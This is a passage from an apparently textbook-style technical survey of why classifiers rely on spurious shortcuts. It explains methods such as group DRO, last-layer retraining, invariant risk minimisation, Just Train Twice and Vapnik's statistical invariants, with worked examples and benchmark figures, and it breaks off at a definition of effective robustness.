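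Each example in the artificial task has 300 numbers. One of them always equals the label, one is a shortcut that is ten times as large and matches the label 90% of the time, and the rest are noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples, more than its number of parameters, classified all of them correctly, with a training loss of about one billionth. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of the time when it did not.

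A large shortcut needs only a small weight. Suppose we have 5,000 examples, ten of which contradict the shortcut, and each example has 1,000 noise numbers. The intended feature can give every example a score of 1 with a weight of 1, for a squared length of 1. The shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1, for a squared length of 0.01, but this leaves the ten counterexamples with a score of −1. Raising each counterexample's score by 2 through its own noise adds about 0.004, which brings the total to about 0.05. The noise weights also slightly change the other examples' scores, and correcting for that raises the total to about 0.15. This is still much less than 1, so the widest-margin rule will not rely on the intended feature alone.

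Puli and colleagues proved that the widest-margin rule depends more on the shortcut than on the intended feature if the shortcut is large enough, the counterexamples are few enough and there are enough noise numbers. The theorem contains unspecified constants, so we cannot tell whether their experiment meets its conditions. Statistical skew may also have contributed to the experiment's result.

They proposed encouraging equal margins instead of wide ones. If the intended feature always has the same size, a rule that uses only this feature gives every example the same margin. A rule that also uses the shortcut gives larger margins to the examples where the shortcut is right. They proved that in their task, with fewer parameters than examples, the only linear rule with equal margins is the one that ignores the shortcut and the noise.

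They tested four losses that stop rewarding increases in a score once it is high enough. One is the penalty on large scores that researchers had earlier proposed to counter gradient starvation. Each figure in the table is the average of two training runs.

| Worst-group accuracy | Usual loss | Four margin-controlling losses |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9% to 80.5% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4% to 82.8% |
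| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8% to 69.9% |

Changing only the loss helped on all three datasets, which is good evidence that the loss contributes to the problem. The size of the gain is less certain, because ordinary training, as tuned by Idrissi and colleagues, did better on Waterbirds than any of these losses. Puli and colleagues suggest that high learning rates and strong penalties on the weights also keep margins small. On CelebA, changing such settings alone changed the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 percentage points. But shortcuts can persist even when training limits the margin, as in the kernel experiments described earlier, so the loss is unlikely to be the only cause.

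The remedy also depends on the intended feature being equally strong in every example. In the calculation with animals at *y*(1, 1) and *y*(3, −1), the weights (0.5, 0.5) give every training example a score of 1, while shape alone gives scores of 1 and 3. A linear rule with equal margins would therefore use the background as well as the shape. A deeper network could first convert the shape into a number of the same size for every animal, but it could also reach equal margins on the training set without doing so.

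## Which training methods reduce reliance on shortcuts?

Changing the loss only partly solves the problem, so most methods also give the learner more information. The most useful information is a group label for every training example, which records both the shortcut feature and the answer (for instance, a cow on sand). Some methods need only a label for each example's source. Others use neither label in training but usually need group labels for tuning.

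### Giving counterexamples more weight

Suppose again that the background matches the animal in 95% of photographs of cows and camels, and that the shape indicates the right animal in 90%. For every photograph with the wrong background, there are 19 with the right one. If each mismatched photograph counts 19 times, the background matches the animal in exactly half of the weighted data and carries no information about the label. The shape rule's weighted error is still 10%, so a learner that minimises weighted error will choose shape over background.

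A weight of 3 would already put the shape ahead, because the background rule's weighted error would be 13.6%. But the background would still be informative, and a model that outputs probabilities would still use it.

But the error on P rises from 5% to 10%. Weights based only on group size can also fail because they ignore how hard each group is. Sagawa and colleagues found this on MultiNLI, where contradictory sentences often contain negation words such as "never", which a network can use as a shortcut. When each group had equal total weight, worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% of ordinary training. Training with these weights seemed to overemphasise the rarest group at the expense of the others.

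### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training, according to how badly the model is doing on each group. It looks for the model that minimises the following quantity:

max over groups *g* of (average loss on group *g*)

Sagawa and colleagues do this with a small addition to stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and repeats three steps:

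1. Draw an example from one of the groups and calculate its loss.
2. Multiply that group's weight by e to the power of the loss times a small step size, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Change the model to reduce the loss on this example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

If one group has a loss of 0.9, another has a loss of 0.1, and the step size is 0.01, 100 updates of each group multiply the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's by 2.2. The extra computation adds less than 5% to the training time.

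For models with a convex loss, some fixed set of weights would give the same result as group DRO, although nobody knows those weights in advance. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. The paper gives a two-point example in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting ends at 1.0.

Group DRO has the same weakness as upweighting when a network can fit every training example. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so there is little difference between groups to correct. With standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised group DRO's accuracy to 86.7%. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 37.8%, so the penalty alone does not explain the gain. When a network can't fit every example, ordinary training fits the common ones at the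 expense of the rare ones.

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. The researchers therefore added *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a constant. This follows Vapnik's structural risk minimisation, which also adds a term for the expected gap between training and test error. With *C* = 2, the best value they found for Waterbirds, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The larger term means that training has to fit the small group more closely. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

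### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO changes the whole network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that this is often unnecessary. The last layer of a classifier computes weighted sums of the features from earlier layers. A network could therefore compute good features for the bird and still misclassify it because the last layer gives too much weight to the background.

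To test this, they trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that varied in how strongly bird type correlated with background. They then measured worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on images of the same birds against plain grey.

| Background matches in training | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

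The network in the bottom row was trained without any birds on the wrong background, but it recognised birds on a grey background about as well as the other networks did. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have had useful features for birds before they were trained on this dataset.

The researchers also trained a network from scratch on digits paired with a second, harder picture, including the digit-and-photograph images that Shah and colleagues had used. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could classify the second picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. When the digit matched the label in every image, the new last layer still worked if the second picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but much less well if it was a car or truck. So even when a network's answers don't depend on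 a feature, the network has often learned to compute it.

In deep feature reweighting, the developer trains a network in the ordinary way, then replaces its last layer with one trained on a small set containing equal numbers of examples from each group. A penalty on the new layer reduces the number of features it uses. The small set should contain examples the network has not trained on, because reusing training examples gave worse results. One likely reason is that the network has memorised some of the minority examples, which makes them look easier than they are.

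The table compares the methods. The first three rows come from Sagawa and colleagues and the last two from Kirichenko and colleagues, who trained their own baseline.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 97.0% | 47.8% | 94.9% |
| Upweighting | 88.0% | 95.1% | 83.3% | 92.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
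| Ordinary training (second baseline) | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Last layer retrained | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Group DRO and last-layer retraining perform about equally well here, and each lowers average accuracy by two to four points. On MultiNLI, group DRO does better, with 77.7% to 74.7%. Idrissi and colleagues came within about six to nine points of both methods on the worst groups by careful tuning alone, and within two to four points by subsampling, which makes the improvement over ordinary training look smaller. All these image results are for ResNet-50, which is small by current standards.

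The main advantage of last-layer retraining is that it takes little compute. It has one setting to tune, and for a dataset the size of ImageNet it takes minutes on a single graphics processor once the features have been computed. But it can only reweight features the network already computes. On images with conflicting shape and texture, an ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with last-layer retraining and to 60.3% with full training.

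Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data. They found that it could improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* points out that retraining the last layer assumes the network has learned both features, an assumption with little theoretical support so far. The paper's theorem describes a case where the network doesn't learn both, so a new last layer would help little. In the simulations with more counterexamples, separate units learned the two features, so a new last layer could reduce the weight on the shortcut units.

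### Looking for what stays the same

Group labels require someone to identify the shortcut first. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut may still know each example's source, such as the hospital or camera. Each source is an environment, and a feature whose link to the label varies between environments is a likely shortcut.

This idea comes from research on causal inference. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, rely on the fact that a quantity's relation to all its direct causes stays the same when something else in the system changes, while its relation to its effects, or to only some of its causes, may change. Their method tests every subset of the measured variables and rejects those whose relation to the target differs between environments. The variables that appear in every remaining subset are, with high probability, direct causes.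 Researchers don't need to know what changed between the environments, as long as the changes didn't act directly on the target. If the environments are identical, the method identifies no causes.

The method suits data such as measurements of gene activity, where each variable means something by itself. It is impractical for photographs because even twenty variables have about a million subsets, and a photograph has far more than twenty pixels. A single pixel is also neither a cause nor an effect of the animal in the picture.

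Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), by Arjovsky and colleagues, has the network learn its own features instead. It looks for a representation Φ, a way of turning an input into features, such that one classifier *w* on top of it is the best possible in every environment at once:

minimise the sum over environments *e* of R*ᵉ*(*w* ∘ Φ), provided that *w* minimises R*ᵉ*(*w* ∘ Φ) in each environment

Here R*ᵉ* is the risk in environment *e*, and *w* ∘ Φ means applying Φ first and then *w*.

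Suppose the photographs of cows and camels come from two countries. The background matches the animal 95% of the time in the first and 80% in the second, while the shape is right 90% of the time in both. In log-odds, the best weight for the background is 2.94 in the first country and 1.39 in the second. The best weight for the shape is 2.20 in both. No single classifier that uses the background can be the best in both countries, so the condition leaves only the shape. (A representation that ignores the whole photograph also satisfies the condition, but its risk is higher.)

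Ordinary training on the pooled photographs can produce a different rule. If three quarters of them come from the first country, the background matches the label in 91.25% of the pool, and the rule with the lowest error relies on the background. Comparing the countries exposes the shortcut because the level of agreement differs between them. If agreement were 95% in both, the comparison would not reveal it.

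The exact problem is too hard to solve for a neural network, so the researchers replaced the condition with a penalty. They fix the classifier as multiplication by 1 and ask whether multiplying all the scores by a slightly different number would reduce the loss in any environment. The penalty is the square of this slope, added up over environments. If a model gives the animal that matches the background a score of *s*, and the background is right with probability *p*, the slope of the logistic loss is

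*s* × (1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) − *p*)

For *s* = 1.95, the slope is −0.146 in the first country and +0.146 in the second. Larger scores would be better in the first country and smaller ones in the second, and no score other than zero makes both slopes zero. For the shape, a score of 2.20 makes both slopes zero.

The main experiment used Colored MNIST, where the network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The researchers gave a quarter of the images the wrong label, so no rule based on the digit could be right more than 75% of the time. The colour matched the label on 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, compared with 73.5% and 73.0% for an ordinary network that saw the digits in grey.

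*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes versions of this experiment in which the colour is the stable feature and the digit is not. The penalised form of IRM failed most clearly in these versions, so its success in the original may depend partly on which feature is stable.

### How many environments are enough?

Comparing two environments can reveal that background colour is an unstable cue, but a background has many properties, and some combination of them may look stable. Suppose that in the first country the colour of the ground matches the animal 95% of the time and its texture 80%, that in the second country the figures are swapped, and that the two properties are independent given the animal. Neither property is stable alone, but a feature that combines them could give an answer when they agree and stay blank when they conflict. In both countries, this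 feature would be right in 76% of photographs, wrong in 1% and blank in 23%.

IRM would accept this feature. It would also select a rule that uses the feature where possible and the shape otherwise, because that rule has an error of 3.3% in both countries, compared with 10% for the shape alone. In a third country, where colour and texture each match only half the time, the rule's error would be 30%. A training environment with 70% agreement for each property would have exposed the feature as unstable, because the feature would have been right in 49% of photographs there and wrong in 9%.

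*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes a model in which some features of each example have a stable relation to the label, while the relation of others varies between environments. It proves that when the input is a linear function of these features, invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds the right rule if there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise, IRM relies on the varying features, even with unlimited data from each environment. For example, if the varying features are 100 numbers that describe the background, the developer needs at least 101 environments.

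The result for non-linear inputs is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that satisfies the penalty almost perfectly and gives nearly the same answers as the ideal rule on the training environments. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model on almost every input, and its accuracy is close to zero if the correlations are reversed. They proved only that such a predictor exists, so training might not find it, but a low penalty doesn't guarantee that training has avoided it.

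Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for the linear case that requires more environments as the representation grows. They called the guarantee pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

### The DomainBed comparison

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), a later paper by two of IRM's developers, compared ordinary training with eight alternatives, including IRM and a version of group DRO that treats each environment as a group. They tested the methods on DomainBed, which they built from seven image datasets, each divided into several environments. Every method got the same network, the same image augmentation (random changes such as cropping and recolouring), and 20 random combinations of settings for each test environment. Over three repetitions of the whole study, they trained 45,900 networks.

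No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. The result for Colored MNIST depended heavily on the data used to choose the settings. The table gives accuracy with each environment in turn as the test set.

| Data used to choose settings | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, IRM | Average of seven datasets, ordinary | Average of seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
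| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM has a large advantage on Colored MNIST only in the bottom row, where settings are chosen using labelled images from the environment that the network is supposed to know nothing about. In the top row, colour predicts the label in both the tuning and the training images, so the settings that score best tend to let the network use colour. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives this as an important reason many methods score lower in DomainBed than in the papers that introduced them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

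The comparison is strong evidence against a general gain from these methods, but weaker evidence about shortcuts in particular, because Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets that deliberately changes the relation between a feature and the label. The others mostly change how the pictures look, for instance from photographs in training to cartoons in testing. On the camera-trap pictures by Beery and colleagues, ordinary training reached 47.2% accuracy, IRM 47.9%, and the best method 49.3%. These differences are small compared with the remaining error.

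Ordinary training also did better here than in earlier publications, probably because of the larger network, the tuning and the augmentation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features. A network trained with every picture randomly recoloured can't rely on colour, which helps if colour is the shortcut but hurts if colour is the intended feature.

### Why one mixed dataset is not enough

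Many datasets come without environment labels. An algorithm can't work out from the pooled examples alone which feature is stable, because they don't contain that information.

Suppose the two countries with 95% and 80% background agreement supply equally many photographs. In the pool, the background is right 87.5% of the time and the shape 90%, independently of each other given the animal. The pool would be exactly the same if the background were right 87.5% of the time in both countries and the shape were right 95% of the time in one and 85% in the other. The shape is the stable feature in the first case and the background in the second, so an algorithm given only the pool must give the same answer in both cases and will be wrong in one of them.

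In 2022, Lin and colleagues proved that without environment labels, no method can learn which features are invariant unless it has further assumptions or information. These could be hints from a teacher or an assumption about which feature a network will learn first.

### Treating early mistakes as minority examples

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) makes an assumption of the second kind. If a network learns the shortcut first, the examples it still gets wrong early in training should mostly be those that contradict the shortcut. The method, JTT, trains a first network for a limited time and collects the training examples it misclassifies. It then trains a second network from scratch, counting each of those examples many times.

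The XOR theorem supports this assumption for one artificial task. If the intended feature were easier to learn, however, JTT would give extra weight to the wrong examples. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, but less well outside that range. A network that trains for too long can memorise the minority examples, which leaves no mistakes to collect.

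On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, so the method found most of the smallest group. But these birds made up only 19% of the collected examples. About 27% were landbirds on water, and just over half were waterbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. The researchers think the method collected so many waterbirds on water because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing these examples lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the benefit seems to come from balancing the classes.

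Replacing each collected example with a random one from the same group made little difference (86.0%). The method therefore appears to work by changing group proportions, much as ordinary upweighting does, rather than by finding especially informative pictures.

JTT reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for ordinary training in the same study. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA, and the CelebA drop was larger than with group DRO or last-layer retraining. JTT's worst-group accuracy was also only one or two points higher than Idrissi and colleagues achieved with carefully tuned ordinary training.

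### The group labels used for tuning

JTT uses no group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues used them on a separate validation set to choose its settings. They also tested JTT and two other methods, CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure, without group labels by choosing the settings with the best average accuracy. CVaR DRO concentrates at each step on the examples with the highest loss, whatever their group. Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side and gives more weight to the examples that are hard for a deliberately biased one. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

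| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

All three methods did worse when tuned without group labels than ordinary training did when tuned with them. Tuning for average accuracy tended to select longer training and weaker penalties on large weights, and networks memorise minority examples under these conditions.

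Kirichenko and colleagues write that virtually all methods use group-labelled data to choose their settings, even those that don't use it in training. They argue that a developer who has such data should also train on it, as their method, last-layer retraining, does. That seems right for these benchmarks. Their method used the same validation labels as JTT, and its worst-group accuracy was about six points higher on Waterbirds and seven points higher on CelebA.

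Tuning can work with few labelled images. JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 labelled images for tuning, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, it reached 82.2% with 993 images. Labelling a hundred pictures by background takes little time, but the developer first has to suspect that the background matters.

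## What did Vapnik propose to add to the data?

Group and environment labels show where each example belongs. In his later work, Vapnik considered what else a teacher could provide. In *Learning Using Privileged Information*, Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) start from the common belief that human students need far fewer examples than any learning machine. Their explanation is that a human teacher gives comments, comparisons and metaphors as well as the right answers.

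### Facts available only during training

Privileged information is information about a training example that will not be available for the inputs the learned rule is used on. Each training example becomes a triplet of input, privileged information and label. Suppose a machine has to classify biopsy images during surgery, when there is no time to consult a pathologist. The training images come with pathologists' written reports, but the learned rule has to work from the image alone. Lecture notes from Princeton University give the example of sorting proteins into families by their amino-acid sequences, with the proteins' 3D structures as privileged information. Slides hosted by MIT describe another example, in which the task was to tell a 5 from an 8 in images of 10 by 10 pixels. An independent expert wrote poetic descriptions of the digits, which the researchers turned into 21 numbers for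 qualities such as "aggressiveness" and "stability".

The theoretical case depends on two learning rates. If some rule in the set fits every training example, the VC bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Otherwise, the bound is the training error plus a term that shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*. Vapnik and Izmailov estimate that learning at the fast rate takes 320 examples where learning at the slow rate takes 100,000.

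They suspect the rate is slow because there is too much to estimate. When no hyperplane separates the classes, a support vector machine gives each example a slack, the amount by which it may fall short of the required margin. With a slack to estimate for every example, the machine has more unknowns than examples. An all-knowing teacher who revealed the slacks of the best possible rule would restore the fast rate. A real teacher doesn't know these slacks but can supply facts from which the machine can estimate them. For instance, a pathologist's report might suggest a biopsy is unusually hard to classify, so the machine should not move the boundary to fit it.

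The fast rate isn't guaranteed with a real teacher, because the machine must also learn to predict the slacks, which it does at the slow rate in standard situations. In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) found that apparent gains in earlier research may not have come from the privileged information. In their own experiments across a wide variety of applications, the leading methods failed to transfer knowledge from it effectively.

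Even a perfect teacher of this kind would not prevent shortcuts, because the slacks are those of the best rule under P. For the cows and camels, that rule relies on the background, so the teacher would help the machine find the shortcut sooner. Ordinary privileged facts can also describe the surroundings. *Learning to Rank* (Sharmanska, 2013) lists attributes for an animal in a photograph, including "water: yes".

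### Averages that the rule must reproduce

The second proposal concerns how to choose among rules. In *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning*, Vapnik (2019) has the learner first select an admissible subset from a wide set of functions, then select one function from that subset. In classical theory, the subset is given.

In learning using statistical invariants, which Vapnik developed with Rauf Izmailov, the teacher helps with the first selection by naming predicates. A predicate ψ(*x*) is any function that turns an input into a number, such as how empty the centre of a handwritten digit is. The labels are 1 and 0, and the rule *f*(*x*) estimates the probability that the label is 1. The rule is admissible only if it satisfies this equation, the statistical invariant, on the training data:

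Σ ψ(*x*) *f*(*x*) = Σ ψ(*x*) *y*

Suppose the task is to recognise zeros, and two of the four training images are zeros. Only those two have the label 1, so the right-hand side is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3.

| Image | Label | Emptiness of centre (ψ) | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round zero | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Narrow zero | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Seven | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
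| One | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Σ ψ(*x*) *f*(*x*) | | | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Sum of squared errors | | | 0.36 | 0.34 | 1.52 |

Rule A puts all four images on the correct side of 0.5 but is not admissible, because it understates how strongly an empty centre is associated with being a zero. Rule C is admissible but gets two images wrong. The second selection is based on low error, so it picks rule B over rule C.

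The simplest predicate is the constant 1. It requires the predicted probabilities to add up to the number of positive examples, which all three rules achieve. *A Maximum Entropy Copula Model for Mixed Data* (2021) identifies these equations as moment constraints, which maximum-entropy models also use.

*Complete statistical theory of learning* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2020) bases the mathematical motivation on two ways a series of estimates can approach the true function. In strong convergence, the distance between the estimate and the truth shrinks to zero. In weak convergence, the average of the product of the estimate and a function ψ approaches the correct value for every possible ψ. Nobody can check every ψ, so the teacher picks a few that matter.

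Predicates and features have opposite effects on the set of possible rules. The rules in the table have four probabilities to set. Each independent invariant is an equation that removes one degree of freedom, so the constant and the empty centre together leave two. A new feature enlarges the set of possible rules by giving the rule another weight to adjust. Vapnik concludes that more predicates should reduce the number of examples needed, while more features increase it.

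Völpel (2022) points out a limit to adding invariants in *Investigating a new approach to classification from statistical learning theory*, a master's thesis at the University of Munich. When there are as many independent invariants as examples, the only admissible rule reproduces every training label, including those that are there by chance.

### What the experiments found

Vapnik's lecture slides, also called *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning*, compare the method with an ordinary support vector machine (SVM) on four standard datasets. The comparison again uses simple predicates, the constant and each measurement.

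| Dataset | Training examples | SVM error | Error with invariants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 71 | 28.42% | 27.52% |
| Diabetes | 151 | 26.97% | 24.56% |
| Diabetes | 304 | 26.35% | 23.78% |
| Diabetes | 612 | 25.43% | 22.60% |
| MAGIC (telescope signals) | 242 | 20.51% | 17.35% |
| MAGIC | 491 | 20.93% | 15.91% |
| MAGIC | 955 | 18.89% | 15.19% |
| MAGIC | 1,903 | 18.03% | 14.25% |
| WPBC (breast cancer) | 134 | 25.48% | 23.02% |
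| Bank marketing | 445 | 12.06% | 10.58% |

On MAGIC, the new method did better with 242 examples than the SVM did with 1,903. In a separate run on the diabetes data, adding another predicate lowered the error from 22.73% to 22.07%. This predicate equalled 1 for patients within a chosen range of body mass index and glucose, and 0 for everyone else. Vapnik recommends looking for such regions, where the current rule contradicts the data, and compares this to physicists looking for observations that contradict a theory.

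The invariants may not account for all of the improvement. The new method also measures error differently, using a "V-matrix" that takes into account where the training examples lie relative to one another. Völpel notes that the tests on real data compared the SVM only with the full method, so they can't separate the effects of the two changes.

He tested the V-matrix and the invariants separately on simulated data with one numerical input, drawing 200 samples at each of four sizes from 25 to 200 examples. The V-matrix gave somewhat better probability estimates, especially in small samples. The invariants brought no systematic improvement, and neither change made a relevant difference to classification accuracy. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference in accuracy, since every method came close to the lowest possible error. He also used only simple predicates, so we can learn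 little from his results about how much an expert's predicates could help.

In the announcement of his lecture *Learning Using Statistical Invariants*, Vapnik (2018) presented the method as a mathematical alternative to the deep learning "heuristic". By 2020, he and Izmailov had a version for neural networks. It enforces the invariants only approximately, by adding a correction to each example's error during training. The correction is proportional to ψ(*x*) and to the amount by which the network currently misses the invariant.

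The slides report three tests of this version on MNIST digits, each with 1,000 training images. A constant predicate reduced the error from 3.1% to 2.9%. A predicate that measured one wave-like pattern in the image reduced it from 3.4% to 3.3%, and sixteen such predicates reduced it from 3.4% to 2.8%. The ordinary network's error varied by up to 0.3 percentage points between tests, which is more than either of the first two gains.

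Vapnik ends by asking for a small set of predicates that would make it possible to reach an error of about 0.5% on MNIST with 600 training images, which deep networks achieve with 60,000. He thinks a small number of predicates may be enough to describe images of the real world, much as Vladimir Propp's 31 elements describe Russian folktales. In his view, the only question left for the theory is how to choose them. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) later proposed a new kind of invariant in *Learning using granularity statistical invariants for classification*, because the original ones require a lot of computation for large datasets.

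### Can an invariant exclude a shortcut?

The teacher chooses the predicate, but the value that the learned function must reproduce comes from the training data. A statistical invariant is therefore a fact about P, whereas invariant risk minimisation is meant to find relations that stay the same across environments.

Suppose 2,000 photographs are drawn from P, half of cows and half of camels. As before, the background is right 95% of the time and the visible shape is right 90% of the time, independently given the animal. One predicate equals 1 for photographs with grass, and another equals 1 for photographs in which the animal looks like a cow. Of the 1,000 photographs with grass, 950 show cows, so the probabilities of "cow" for those photographs must add up to 950. For the photographs with cow-shaped animals, they must add up to 900.

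| Rule | Sum for grass (950 required) | Sum for cow shape (900 required) |
|---|---|---|
| Background only (0.95 on grass, 0.05 on sand) | 950 | 824 |
| Shape only (0.9 for cow shape, 0.1 for camel shape) | 788 | 900 |
| Best combination of both | 950 | 900 |

A teacher who chooses the grass predicate preserves the spurious correlation and excludes the rule that would work best when backgrounds change. Choosing the shape predicate instead excludes the rule that uses only the background. But the rule that best combines shape and background satisfies both invariants, and it follows the background whenever the two features conflict. No choice of predicates can exclude this rule, because every invariant holds for the true probabilities under P, apart from sampling error.

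A good predicate can do more when the intended feature is reliable. Suppose the shape is always right and the background is still right 95% of the time. All 1,000 cow-shaped animals are now cows, so their probabilities must add up to 1,000, which means each must be 1. The constant predicate then forces all the other probabilities to be 0. A learner that would have relied on the easier background feature, as Shah and colleagues' networks relied on their easier feature, must now give the same answers as the shape rule.

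But it has to give them only on the training photographs, so a large network could use the background and memorise the 100 exceptions. Völpel shows that a rule that reproduces every training label satisfies every invariant, whatever the predicates are. For the same reason, if the background matched the animal in all 2,000 photographs, no invariant could separate the shape rule from the background rule.

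### Marking what the model should ignore

A teacher can also point to parts of an image. Sharmanska treats two kinds of mark as privileged information: boxes that show where an object is, and rationales, in which annotators indicate the reasons for a label. Other methods turn such marks into a prohibition. A person marks the regions that should not matter, and training penalises the model if small changes there would change its score *s*:

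total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ over marked pixels (∂*s*/∂pixel)²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a linear rule, each derivative is a weight, so the effect is easy to calculate. The earlier model had one number for shape and one for background. If every training example is at *y*(1, 1), the widest-margin rule again has weights (0.5, 0.5) and gives a new animal at *y*(1, −1) a score of 0. Training minimises the squared length of the weights. If we add nine times the square of the background weight to that quantity, the best weights become about (0.91, 0.09), and the new animal's score rises to 0.82, on the correct side of the boundary.

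In this calculation, the background predicts the correct label for every training example, so statistical invariants could not have helped. The penalty can help because it depends on how the score would change if the background changed, not just on the model's answers to the training examples.

The method needs a shortcut that occupies a region someone can mark, such as a copyright tag or a laterality marker. The shortcut in the pneumonia study was the hospital, which could not be marked this way because most regions of an X-ray revealed which hospital it came from. Marking them all would also have meant marking most of the lungs.

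## Do larger models and broader training data remove shortcuts?

Predicates and marked regions require a person who knows what the model should use or ignore. Developers of large models mostly train bigger networks on far more data from many more sources instead, and hope that no single source's shortcuts will matter much.

### Accuracy on the line

The case for this approach begins with a pattern that Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) reported in *Accuracy on the Line*. They tested more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy on P against its accuracy on a shifted test set. On many datasets, the points fell close to a line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%.

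The models lost accuracy under these shifts, but a model that was more accurate on P was almost always more accurate on the shifted data too. Changing the model's size, training it for longer or giving it more examples from P moved both accuracies along the same line.

The researchers also derived such a line for linear classifiers in a simple setting, where each class forms a round cloud of points. Let Φ⁻¹ convert an accuracy into standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then, for some constant *k* that depends on the shift:

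Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) ≈ *k* × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P)

If *k* is 0.7, an accuracy of 80% on P becomes 72% on Q, 95% becomes 88%, and 99% becomes 95%.

The derivation assumes that the shift moves the class averages in a random direction, unrelated to the model. In many dimensions, such a shift hardly affects any particular linear rule. A shift that makes a shortcut fail is different, because it changes a feature the model uses. In the cow and camel example, the background rule was better than the shape rule on P but worse on Q.

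Miller and colleagues found real cases where one accuracy does not reliably predict the other. One was Camelyon17, in which models detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new one ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph the tissue. The spread remained after averaging ten training runs of each model. Strong image augmentation reduced it considerably but did not remove it.

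### Effective robustness

If accuracy on Q usually rises with accuracy on P, a higher score on Q does not show that a model handles the shift any better. Researchers therefore ask how far it lies above the line. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on Q minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its score on P:

effective robustness = accuracy on Q − β(accuracy on P)

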